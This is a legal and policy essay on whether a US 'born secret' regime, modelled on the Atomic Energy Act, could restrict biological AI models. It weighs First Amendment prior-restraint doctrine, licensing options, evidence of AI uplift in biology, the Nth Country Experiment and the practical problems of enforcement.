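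Whether a ban could survive also depends on other defences, such as screening DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA to order belong to an industry group with a common procedure for checking customers and the sequences they request. In June 2026 researchers, AI companies and biotechnology firms asked Congress to make such checks compulsory. A judge might ask why the government wanted to stop a scientific publication when Congress had not yet required these checks. The government could reply that screening is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

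The government would be most likely to fail on the word "surely" in Stewart's test, because it would have to show what unknown people will do with the model and that they will succeed. On the evidence available in 2026, it would probably lose under the full test. Under Warren's looser version, which required only a likelihood of serious harm, the result would depend heavily on each side's expert witnesses.

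### Evidence about novices

The most informative evidence about novices comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments. Three core tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

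Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. A lawyer for the university would present this as proof that access to AI did not give novices the skills of virologists.

The government's lawyer would answer that the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. The models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026.

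Both lawyers could cite the five people who succeeded without a chatbot. The government's lawyer could point out that some novices can learn the laboratory work in eight weeks. The university's lawyer could respond that someone with a good laboratory and an internet connection may not need AI, so suppressing a model would not stop them.

The chatbots were weakest at a task in which participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right materials, and they often gave wrong answers. Newer systems do better on such computer-based work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading general models equipped with software tools match or exceed human experts on its biology tasks. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot successfully used to assemble DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes another 2026 study, in which novices with chatbots were 4.16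 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. These results make the mid-2025 trial less reassuring, but a judge could not simply apply them to laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found a much smaller benefit.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or an existing open model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material help. The trial is too weak to support that conclusion, because it had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work. Even so, the comparison with Kimi K3 is relevant, because a court would have to ask whether an equally capable model was already on the internet. If one was, an order against a new model would prevent very little. The *Progressive* dispute ended because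 of a similar problem, when a newspaper printed another account of the secret.

### Evidence about skilled users

The government's best evidence concerns people who already have training. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it could not say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treated the model as having that ability. It judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success". In September it reached the same two judgements about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

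One of the June exercises would impress a judge. Anthropic paired each of six biologists, three of whom were plant disease specialists, with an expert in using chatbots, and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

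The university's lawyer would point out that the teams produced plans on paper for a beneficial purpose. In a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological attacks with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. These teams said the model helped least with obtaining and producing the biological agent. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September judgement, notes that the judgement depends mostly on exercises with human participants, and that the results of those exercises reflect the participants as well as the model.

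Anthropic's findings suggest that helping skilled users is a more serious concern than helping complete beginners. The findings would support a claim that releasing a similar model without safeguards increases the risk of an attack, but they do not show that an attack would surely follow.

### What is missing for biological AI models

These studies all concern general chatbots, while the proposed law would cover biological AI models. No comparable trial seems to have measured whether a biological model helps people make a dangerous virus. The government could point to the working bacteriophages that scientists designed with Evo 2, and to an experiment in which further training improved the model's predictions about human viruses. Neither involved making a virus that infects people, so an expert witness would have to rely largely on judgement to connect these results to a human pandemic.

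In one test, Anthropic asked its chatbots to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a biological model trained on protein sequences. This is only one task, and Anthropic did not compare its chatbots with the best specialised tool available. But if the result holds more widely, a secrecy law limited to biological AI models would restrict many university laboratories and not cover some of the most capable systems.

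Researchers could collect better evidence without making anything dangerous. They could ask trained biologists to improve a harmless virus, give half of them a biological AI model, and test all the designs in a laboratory. Comparing the two groups would measure how much the model adds to what skilled people can already do. A court would still have to decide how far the result applied to a human pathogen, but it would have stronger evidence than a list of capabilities that worry experts.

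### Secrecy at creation

Congress could write the restriction in three main ways. It could make a model secret as soon as it exists, require a licence before release, or punish developers after they release something dangerous.

Mark and Scher call a direct government ban on publishing private speech a "classic" prior restraint, whether the ban comes from a statute, a court or an official. They say that classifying privately produced AI research is also a classic prior restraint once the government enforces the classification. A born-secret law for biology would be one too, so courts would presume it unconstitutional.

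Their definition is somewhat broader than the Supreme Court's in *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which they quote. The Court described prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders" that forbid a communication in advance. Under that definition, a born-secret statute's criminal penalties would be punishment after the fact, and the prior restraint would come when a judge issued an injunction or an official refused permission to publish. The narrower definition would not save the law, because the law's main purpose would be to prevent the file's release.

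A born-secret rule would make a model file secret as soon as it was created, before anyone had examined its danger. If the government sued to block the file's release, a judge applying Stewart's test would still require proof of the danger from that particular file, so its secret status would do little to justify the ban under the Constitution. The government could win some cases with strong evidence, but it would have difficulty defending a ban on the whole category.

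### A licence before release

A licensing law would require developers to get an agency's permission before posting certain models. Mark and Scher call this an "administrative" prior restraint, because it sets up an approval procedure instead of banning publication outright. Courts accept such restraints more readily if the procedure protects the applicant.

The standard precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for censoring films. Drawing on *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher list four safeguards. The law must have clear standards for approval, the agency must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The lack of such safeguards was one reason the court ruled against the encryption licences in *Bernstein*, though that ruling was later withdrawn.

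These rules might give the agency a few weeks to act on the influenza model. To stop the release, it would have to go to a judge and prove its case. If it missed the deadline, the group could publish. Testing what a new biological model can do may take longer than a few weeks, and an agency with the burden of proof and little evidence would have to let most models through. That makes the licence weaker as a safety measure, but it is also the main reason a court might accept it.

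Good procedure would not by itself justify refusing a licence. A film board could permanently ban only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones. If a scientific paper is protected, it remains protected after a prompt and fair hearing, and a judge might treat a final refusal as a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher are too optimistic if they expect that calling the restriction a licence would solve this problem. Licensing has a clear advantage only while officials are deciding, because a short delay is much easier to defend than permanent secrecy.

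A court would also have to decide whether the licensing rule restricts speech because of its subject. If so, the rule is "content-based" and must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. A "content-neutral" rule only has to be substantially related to an important interest and leave people other reasonable ways to communicate.

A ban on publishing measurements of how influenza spreads would almost certainly be content-based. A licensing requirement for model weights alone is more likely to be content-neutral, because the government could argue that the requirement regulates what the file can do and leaves researchers free to publish their paper. Courts have often accepted this type of argument for software. In 2008, for example, a federal trial court in Arizona upheld charges against an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting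 nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech.

Preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling interest under strict scrutiny, so the dispute would be about whether the law is narrowly tailored. The university could argue that the law covers too much because it restricts models that pose no danger, and too little if it omits capable chatbots and leaves DNA orders unchecked. The government could answer with *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that a narrowly tailored law need not be "perfectly tailored".

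### Punishment after publication

Congress could instead let developers publish at their own risk and make it a crime to release something dangerous. The heavy presumption against prior restraints would not apply, though the law would still have to satisfy the ordinary First Amendment tests. A jury would decide guilt after hearing what the defendant released and what the defendant knew.

The government's most useful precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An advocacy group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to a Kurdish and a Sri Lankan organisation that the United States had designated as terrorist groups. A federal law banned "material support" for such groups, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for this teaching. The Court called the fight against terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order" and did not require proof that either group was about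 to attack. It accepted that help with a peaceful activity could strengthen a violent organisation.

Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could apply to an open AI model that makes it easier for dangerous people to obtain biological weapons. *Holder* supports the government on one point, since it shows that a court can restrict speech to prevent a harm that is neither certain nor imminent. But the law in *Holder* concerned help for designated groups, and a university that posts a model for everyone has not chosen to help a terrorist. The case also involved a criminal prohibition, so it does not show that the government could get an injunction against a publication on the same evidence.

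The main reason for wanting a born-secret law is to stop copying, and punishment comes too late to do that. It might still deter universities and established companies, which have a lot to lose, but it would do less to deter an anonymous developer or one abroad. A trial could also spread dangerous information. Mark and Scher explain that officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline because a prosecution may force them to reveal or confirm more secrets. Prosecutors might have to prove in court that a biologist's design works in order to convict her.

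A law that punishes publication after the fact would be the easiest to defend in court, and one that makes information secret from the moment it is created would be the hardest. Of the laws that could stop a release, a licence requirement would be the easiest to defend, especially if it covered only model weights, applied to a small group of models and gave a judge the final decision within weeks. Extending it to scientific papers would make it resemble the film censorship that the Supreme Court rejected in *Freedman*.

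### Fair notice and "reason to believe"

Courts can also strike down a criminal law for being too vague. People must be able to tell what the law forbids, and it must not let officials decide case by case whom to punish. Courts are especially strict when a vague law could deter lawful speech.

Warren ruled that the Atomic Energy Act was not vague or overbroad "as applied to this case", but he did not explain why. The question was fairly easy because officials had warned the editors before publication. His ruling gives little guidance on a scientist who has received no warning and does not know her result is secret.

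Biology would have many such scientists. A student might train a model to study how influenza evolves and discover only later that it predicts which variants will evade immunity. Under a born-secret law, sharing the model could have been illegal from the moment training ended, and the student, like the imaginary engineer with her textbooks, would have had no way to check whether it was.

The Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" requirement would leave an ordinary scientist fairly safe if prosecutors had to prove she had reason to believe that somebody *would* use the model to injure the country. It would also protect most developers who release a risky model in the sincere hope of helping medicine. A biological law with the looser standard that Warren applied would catch more people, but a scientist would have to predict how a jury might later judge her caution. Under either standard,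 she might keep a lawful result to herself because a lawyer could not promise that publishing it was legally safe.

Congress could reduce the problem by punishing only people who release a model after receiving written official notice about it. Developers would then know exactly what they could not post. But the government would have to find each model first, which would give up the main advantage of treating models as secret from the moment they are created. A licence requirement would instead make developers contact the government, but the law would have to state clearly when they must apply.

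A clear rule could list particular virus families and types of measurement, and require an application for any model trained on such data. A graduate student could follow it without guessing how a terrorist might use her work. But it would also cover many harmless models, which would make it harder to defend as narrowly tailored. A rule that covered only models "likely to contribute to a pandemic" would be narrower as written but much less clear. The drafters could partly avoid this tradeoff by using the clear rule to decide who must apply, and a stricter test of danger to decide which releases the government may stop.

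### Why Congress would have to act

No agency can get these powers by reinterpreting the Atomic Energy Act, because Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of July 2026 Congress had not given any agency broad authority over AI, in general or in the biological sciences. The United States also had no single biosecurity law, and the only enforceable federal penalties the Service identified were in a programme covering certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

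The bills it describes would not create a born-secret regime. Some deal with DNA synthesis. Others would make biological data easier to use, whereas a born-secret law would restrict access to it. One of these would set standards to make datasets ready for AI models, and another would have the Secretary of Energy set up a central resource for access to biological data.

The Supreme Court's recent decisions in *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Loper Bright* make it risky for an agency to act without a new statute. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models in general would count as a major question requiring clear authority from Congress. An agency might argue that a rule covering only a few biological models is a smaller matter, since those models earn far less money than chatbots. But the power to forbid scientists to publish is politically significant even if little money is involved.

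Other existing laws are poorly suited to banning release. The 2023 executive order that required reports on large biological models relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think a president might stretch that Act to collect information about training runs, but not to block publication of weights or classify research.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for general users. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The dispute concerned cyberattacks, not biology. The department had imposed a licence requirement by letter, without first publishing a rule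 or inviting comments.

The Commerce Department based its order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on an export regulation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It also questions whether letting someone query a model on a company's servers counts as exporting it. One customer, a legal technology firm, sued on 23 June. The department ended the order a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

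Export law fits the weights of an open biological model better, because a foreign user receives the file itself. But the export rules exempt widely published software, an exception the Harvard Law Review essay links to the First Amendment. The department might try to send a letter before the upload, when the exception would not yet apply. The letter would impose a licence requirement without the published standard and guarantee of prompt court review that make a licence defensible. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process".

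The statute would also have to account for the time agencies need to write rules. Mark and Scher list up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, at least 30 days for public comment and up to 90 more days to review the final version. Approval to collect information from developers can take longer still. The steps they list add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208. An agency that had to repeat this process whenever models improved would often be using outdated definitions.

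They want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. For a biological law, skipping public comment would save time but take away an opportunity for virologists and vaccine makers to point out that a definition covers their ordinary work. Congress could instead allow temporary rules that take effect at once and expire unless the agency completes the full process. The agency could then respond quickly to a new type of model, and scientists would still have a chance to correct the agency's mistakes.

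## Whether the regime would work in practice

Even if Congress passed a clear born-secret law for biology and the courts upheld it, the law would fail if dangerous models reached the people it was meant to stop. Control of nuclear weapons did not depend on secrecy alone, because a country with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### How scarce materials helped nuclear secrecy

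According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that the project's hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and that building the bomb was easier once the materials were available. A leaked design was therefore less dangerous than it might have been, because whoever had it still needed large factories that other governments could look for. The scarcity of materials also made the secrecy law easier to tolerate, since few people outside the government had any use for a weapon design.

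Biology has no material like plutonium. Dangerous pathogens occur in nature, hospitals find them in patients, and vaccine makers have to grow and study them. Much of the equipment used to work with them is standard in biological laboratories.

The companies that make DNA to order are the closest thing to a chokepoint. Moulange and colleagues list 25 safeguards for biological design tools and count the screening of DNA orders among the seven most promising. But screening is harder than inspecting nuclear material, because a screener has to judge from a sequence what it would do in a living body, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium. Screening also doesn't catch pathogens that people collect from nature.

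Skill is a practical barrier to biological misuse. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, because harmful agents are difficult to make and deliver. But a government can't restrict laboratory experience the way it restricts plutonium, because people gain that experience in ordinary medical research.

Mark and Scher note that only nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one. They suggest that born secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this record. Controls on materials could also explain it, so it is weak evidence of how much secrecy achieved by itself. A government experiment in the 1960s comes closer to separating the effects of secrecy from those of material controls.

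### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left. None of the three had training in weapons physics, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), an official report that the government later released with heavy cuts. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever country might get the bomb next.

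The physicists could read anything unclassified. They could also ask Livermore staff to run calculations and experiments, provided the staff used only published information and techniques. By December 1966 they had submitted a final design. The project took about three person-years of work, almost half of which they spent writing reports.

They learned whether the design would work only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, who helped oversee the experiment, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. The explosion would have been roughly as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

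*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that an official study had found "essentially no secrets left" in the design of nuclear weapons. The study caused a stir when it came to public attention in 2003. If the finding was right, a few clever people could work out in a couple of years what the government had spent two decades guarding.

But the experiment does not show that design secrecy was worthless, because it tested secrecy as it stood in 1964, after many leaks and official releases. The physicists knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and could read two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They were also in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. Stricter secrecy might have worked for longer,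 though no government has managed to keep a whole field of science closed for decades.

The organisers also left out the most expensive parts of a weapons programme: producing nuclear material and solving engineering and fabrication problems. One appendix to the summary report estimated that a plutonium plant would need a staff of several hundred and cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, far more than the salaries of three physicists.

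The result might have been different for a hydrogen bomb. The physicists thought their own design was credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Secrecy may therefore last longer when a designer needs difficult experiments to find out whether an idea works. Biological designs often need such experiments too, which is one of the better arguments that some secrecy in biology could be useful.

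The National Security Archive calls access to nuclear material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, but still thinks design information deserves special protection. That position is reasonable because controls on material and information reinforce each other. In biology, secrecy would have to prevent misuse with much less help from material controls. Some of the models it would protect, such as the protein model RoseTTAFold, are also cheap to recreate.

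### How officials would find a secret model

Large nuclear projects are hard to hide from specialists. The chemist Harold Urey testified in 1945 that the growth of the Manhattan Project had been "quite obvious to all our scientific friends" outside it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, believed that by late 1944 every physicist in the country knew what the laboratory was doing. Quist found a published minerals yearbook for 1943 that described a secret government programme as greatly stimulating uranium production.

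Developing a biological model leaves fewer traces than developing a nuclear weapon. Evo 2 used 2,048 advanced chips, and a company renting out that many would probably notice, but RoseTTAFold used only eight. A team that further trains an existing open model may need very little computing power, and the rental would not reveal what the model could do.

Officials would mostly have to rely on developers to come forward. The centrifuge companies of the 1960s had to deal with the government because they needed permits and uranium, but a university group needs neither. It may also not realise that the model it has built counts as secret. If officials first hear of the model when the group uploads it, the law will have failed to control it before release, which is the one advantage it had over ordinary classification.

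A colleague might report the model sooner, but only if she recognises the danger and knows whom to tell. The law would also need to protect her, because she could break it by describing a secret result to an official who has no clearance, even if she was trying to comply.

Mark and Scher believe that it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to monitor secrecy in AI research without a strong classification scheme. Such a scheme would clarify officials' powers, but they could still be unaware that a particular file exists. Governments can lose track even of their own secrets. In early 2023, classified documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, an online messaging service. The FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who later pleaded guilty, but the documents had already spread.

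### Creators without clearances

Livermore gave its three physicists high-level security clearances before they began, because any design they produced would be secret as soon as it existed. Someone joked that their briefing should be marked "Unclassified-Restricted Data", since it was secret by law even though they had drawn everything in it from unclassified sources.

This arrangement worked because Livermore knew in advance what the physicists were trying to make. A university group that accidentally trains a dangerous model would have no clearances when it needed them. Its members might include students and visitors from several countries, some of whom could never get a clearance. On a strict reading of the law, the group would have to stop discussing its own work internally, and perhaps hand it over.

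Congress could ease this problem. A milder version arose in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear reactors and their engineers needed access to some of the government's secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission created a limited "L" clearance for the less sensitive information. A biological law could go further and let creators keep using their own results until an official had reviewed them.

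But a laboratory allowed to keep a secret model would have to protect it from theft. Moulange and colleagues warn that developers of biological tools often lack the money and expertise for strong cybersecurity. If the government took the model for safekeeping, the laboratory could lose years of work because of a danger it had not foreseen. Other laboratories would hear about it, and some would avoid similar research.

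### Enforcement that reveals the secret

Norris Bradbury warned in 1945 that asking authors to cut a passage would confirm its contents. To avoid a similar problem, the organisers of the Nth Country Experiment kept the physicists away from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with them about the work only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have revealed that they were on the right track.

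The Department of Energy still takes similar care. When it released records of the experiment, it removed the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had used. Anyone could have read those publications, but the list would have shown which ones were useful.

Openness about enforcement has the same drawback. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* (2018) requires the government to publish a notice whenever it restricts privately generated information. In a small field, even a vague notice that officials had restricted an influenza model might let rivals guess which group had made it and look up that group's earlier papers. A law without public notices would avoid that risk, but officials could then suppress research without anyone knowing how often.

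Broad rules reveal less than decisions about particular results do. If every scientist working with a listed virus family has to ask permission, outsiders can infer little from a refusal about whether the scientist's result is correct. But many scientists with harmless results also have to ask.

In biology, officials may not know whether a design works. Their orders would then reveal less, because an outsider could not tell a dangerous design from a useless one that officials had restricted out of caution. But this protection would last only if officials regularly restricted useless designs, which would be hard to justify to the scientists who made them.

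The government sometimes drops a prosecution because it fears revealing more secrets in court, and prosecutors rarely charge the nuclear offence at all. In 2008, for example, the government charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage for Israel after he shared about 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data. Mark and Scher think he had plainly broken the Atomic Energy Act too. Prosecutors had another law available because Kadish had passed on government documents. They might have no such alternative against a biologist who shared only her own work.

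### Developers in other countries

The Atomic Energy Act claimed to cover discoveries made abroad, but it gave Washington no power over foreign physicists. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1965 that "science cannot for long be kept under lock and key." He argued that other countries had their own scientists and uranium, and that if the United States refused to share peaceful nuclear technology, someone else might supply it without asking for any promises about its use.

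The United States traded access to nuclear technology for safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It could try something similar in biology by offering foreign scientists supervised access to good data or models if their governments adopted common rules. A purely American secrecy law would offer other countries no such incentive, and some might welcome the researchers and companies it drove away.

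*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause on general AI might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This is the best available guess at how much time one country can gain by stopping. All four main authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, and Scher also co-wrote the legal study with Mark. The lead could be shorter for biological models, because most cost far less to train, or longer if a model depended on rare measurements that only an American laboratory had made.

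### Whether the rules could keep pace

An agency would need detailed rules on which models and data the law covered. According to Mark and Scher's figures, the time a significant rule takes after drafting depends mainly on the length of the public comment period.

| Stage | 30-day comment period | 60-day comment period | 180-day comment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First White House review, at most | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
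| Public comment | 30 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| Final White House review, at most | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total | 210 days | 240 days | 360 days |

These totals leave out the time the agency needs to draft the rule, answer the comments and get approval to collect information from developers. A new rule would therefore probably take around a year, and a complicated one could easily take longer.

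Nobody seems to have counted how often important biological models appear, but the largest ones may appear infrequently. Evo 2 came out in February 2025 and was still the largest fully open model of its kind 17 months later. An agency could probably keep up with that pace. Smaller models would be harder to keep up with. RoseTTAFold took four weeks to train, so a team could train a similar model seven times in a row during the shortest of these procedures.

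If rulemaking were slow, a licensing law would let developers freely release a new type of model until the agency added it to the list. A born-secret law with a broad definition would instead make such models secret from the start, so slow rulemaking would delay the release of harmless ones. Advocates can fairly claim that the born-secret law is safer, but it would leave scientists waiting months for permission to share ordinary work, and some would ignore a law that seemed absurd.

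Federal law already lets agencies skip public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs, and on other rules when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey which found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. A federal appeals court let the aviation authorities use the good-cause exception for a rule issued in 2003, more than a year after the September 2001 attacks, to keep security risks from holding pilots' licences.

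An agency that relies on the exception to public comment can still lose in court. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a federal judge blocked the national mask requirement for public transport partly because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not properly justified skipping public comment. The exemptions that Mark and Scher want Congress to write into the statute would reduce this risk, but they wouldn't give the agency the evidence it needs to justify a rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't explained its reasons, and in this field some of those reasons might be secret.

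### What a delay would be worth

Advocates of a born-secret law can accept most of these problems and still argue that the law would help, even if it did not stop everyone. Withholding a result sometimes delays a rival, as withholding the 1940 graphite measurement may have done, and even a year's delay could matter if governments used it to improve DNA screening or stockpile treatments. Most universities and companies also obey the law. If they kept their most dangerous models private, a malicious user would have fewer to choose from and might have to build one herself.

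The argument that developers would obey the law is strongest when they know what it requires. The companies and scientists who gave way to the Atomic Energy Commission usually did so after an official had told them what to stop or cut. A developer who hears from no official and cannot tell whether her model is secret may break the law unintentionally by uploading it. One such upload could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint, because other people can copy the file indefinitely.

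Advocates might answer that a permanent expert body could settle doubtful cases as they arose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a partial model. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned research that would bring superintelligence closer, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and the coalition could change the training limits as the technology improved.

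The treaty would make large models much easier to detect than a born-secret law would, because it would track the chips. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban collections of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. Evo 2 took more than twice as many operations as the treaty would allow, so the treaty would forbid a repeat unless the coalition made an exception for biology. RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, so anyone could train a model like it without approval. To find small biological models, inspectors would again have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

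Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that the inspections could leak sensitive information. They would accept the loss of some useful AI because they fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who wants to restrict influenza research to prevent a pandemic needs a separate argument, since much of that research is also meant to prevent pandemics.

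The regime could greatly hinder medicine. Moulange and colleagues note that accurate biological models speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens, and that several molecules designed with AI had reached early clinical trials by 2023. A law that keeps the dangerous use of such a model secret may therefore keep the medical use secret too. Copying the nuclear rules on foreign cooperation would make this worse, because the 1954 Act forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries except under special agreements.

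Secrecy can also slow down the people who are allowed to know. Leo Szilard complained in 1945 that the government had divided up information on the bomb project so strictly that American scientists missed an important possibility in 1940. British scientists, who could talk more freely, told them about it the next year. Szilard believed the United States would probably have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe without this mistake. He disliked the Army's rules and may have exaggerated, but he also described scientists who deliberately broke them to keep the project moving.

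Zhang and Henderson support their doubts about controlling information by noting that Howard Morland and John Aristotle Phillips pieced together public facts without AI. Those doubts are more serious for biology, because it has no material like plutonium to control instead. Measures closer to the laboratory can work without anyone first discovering a secret. A company that checks its DNA orders might catch a dangerous one whether the customer used an American model, a foreign model or no model. The checks are imperfect, but they would hinder vaccine research much less than a rule that made its results secret.
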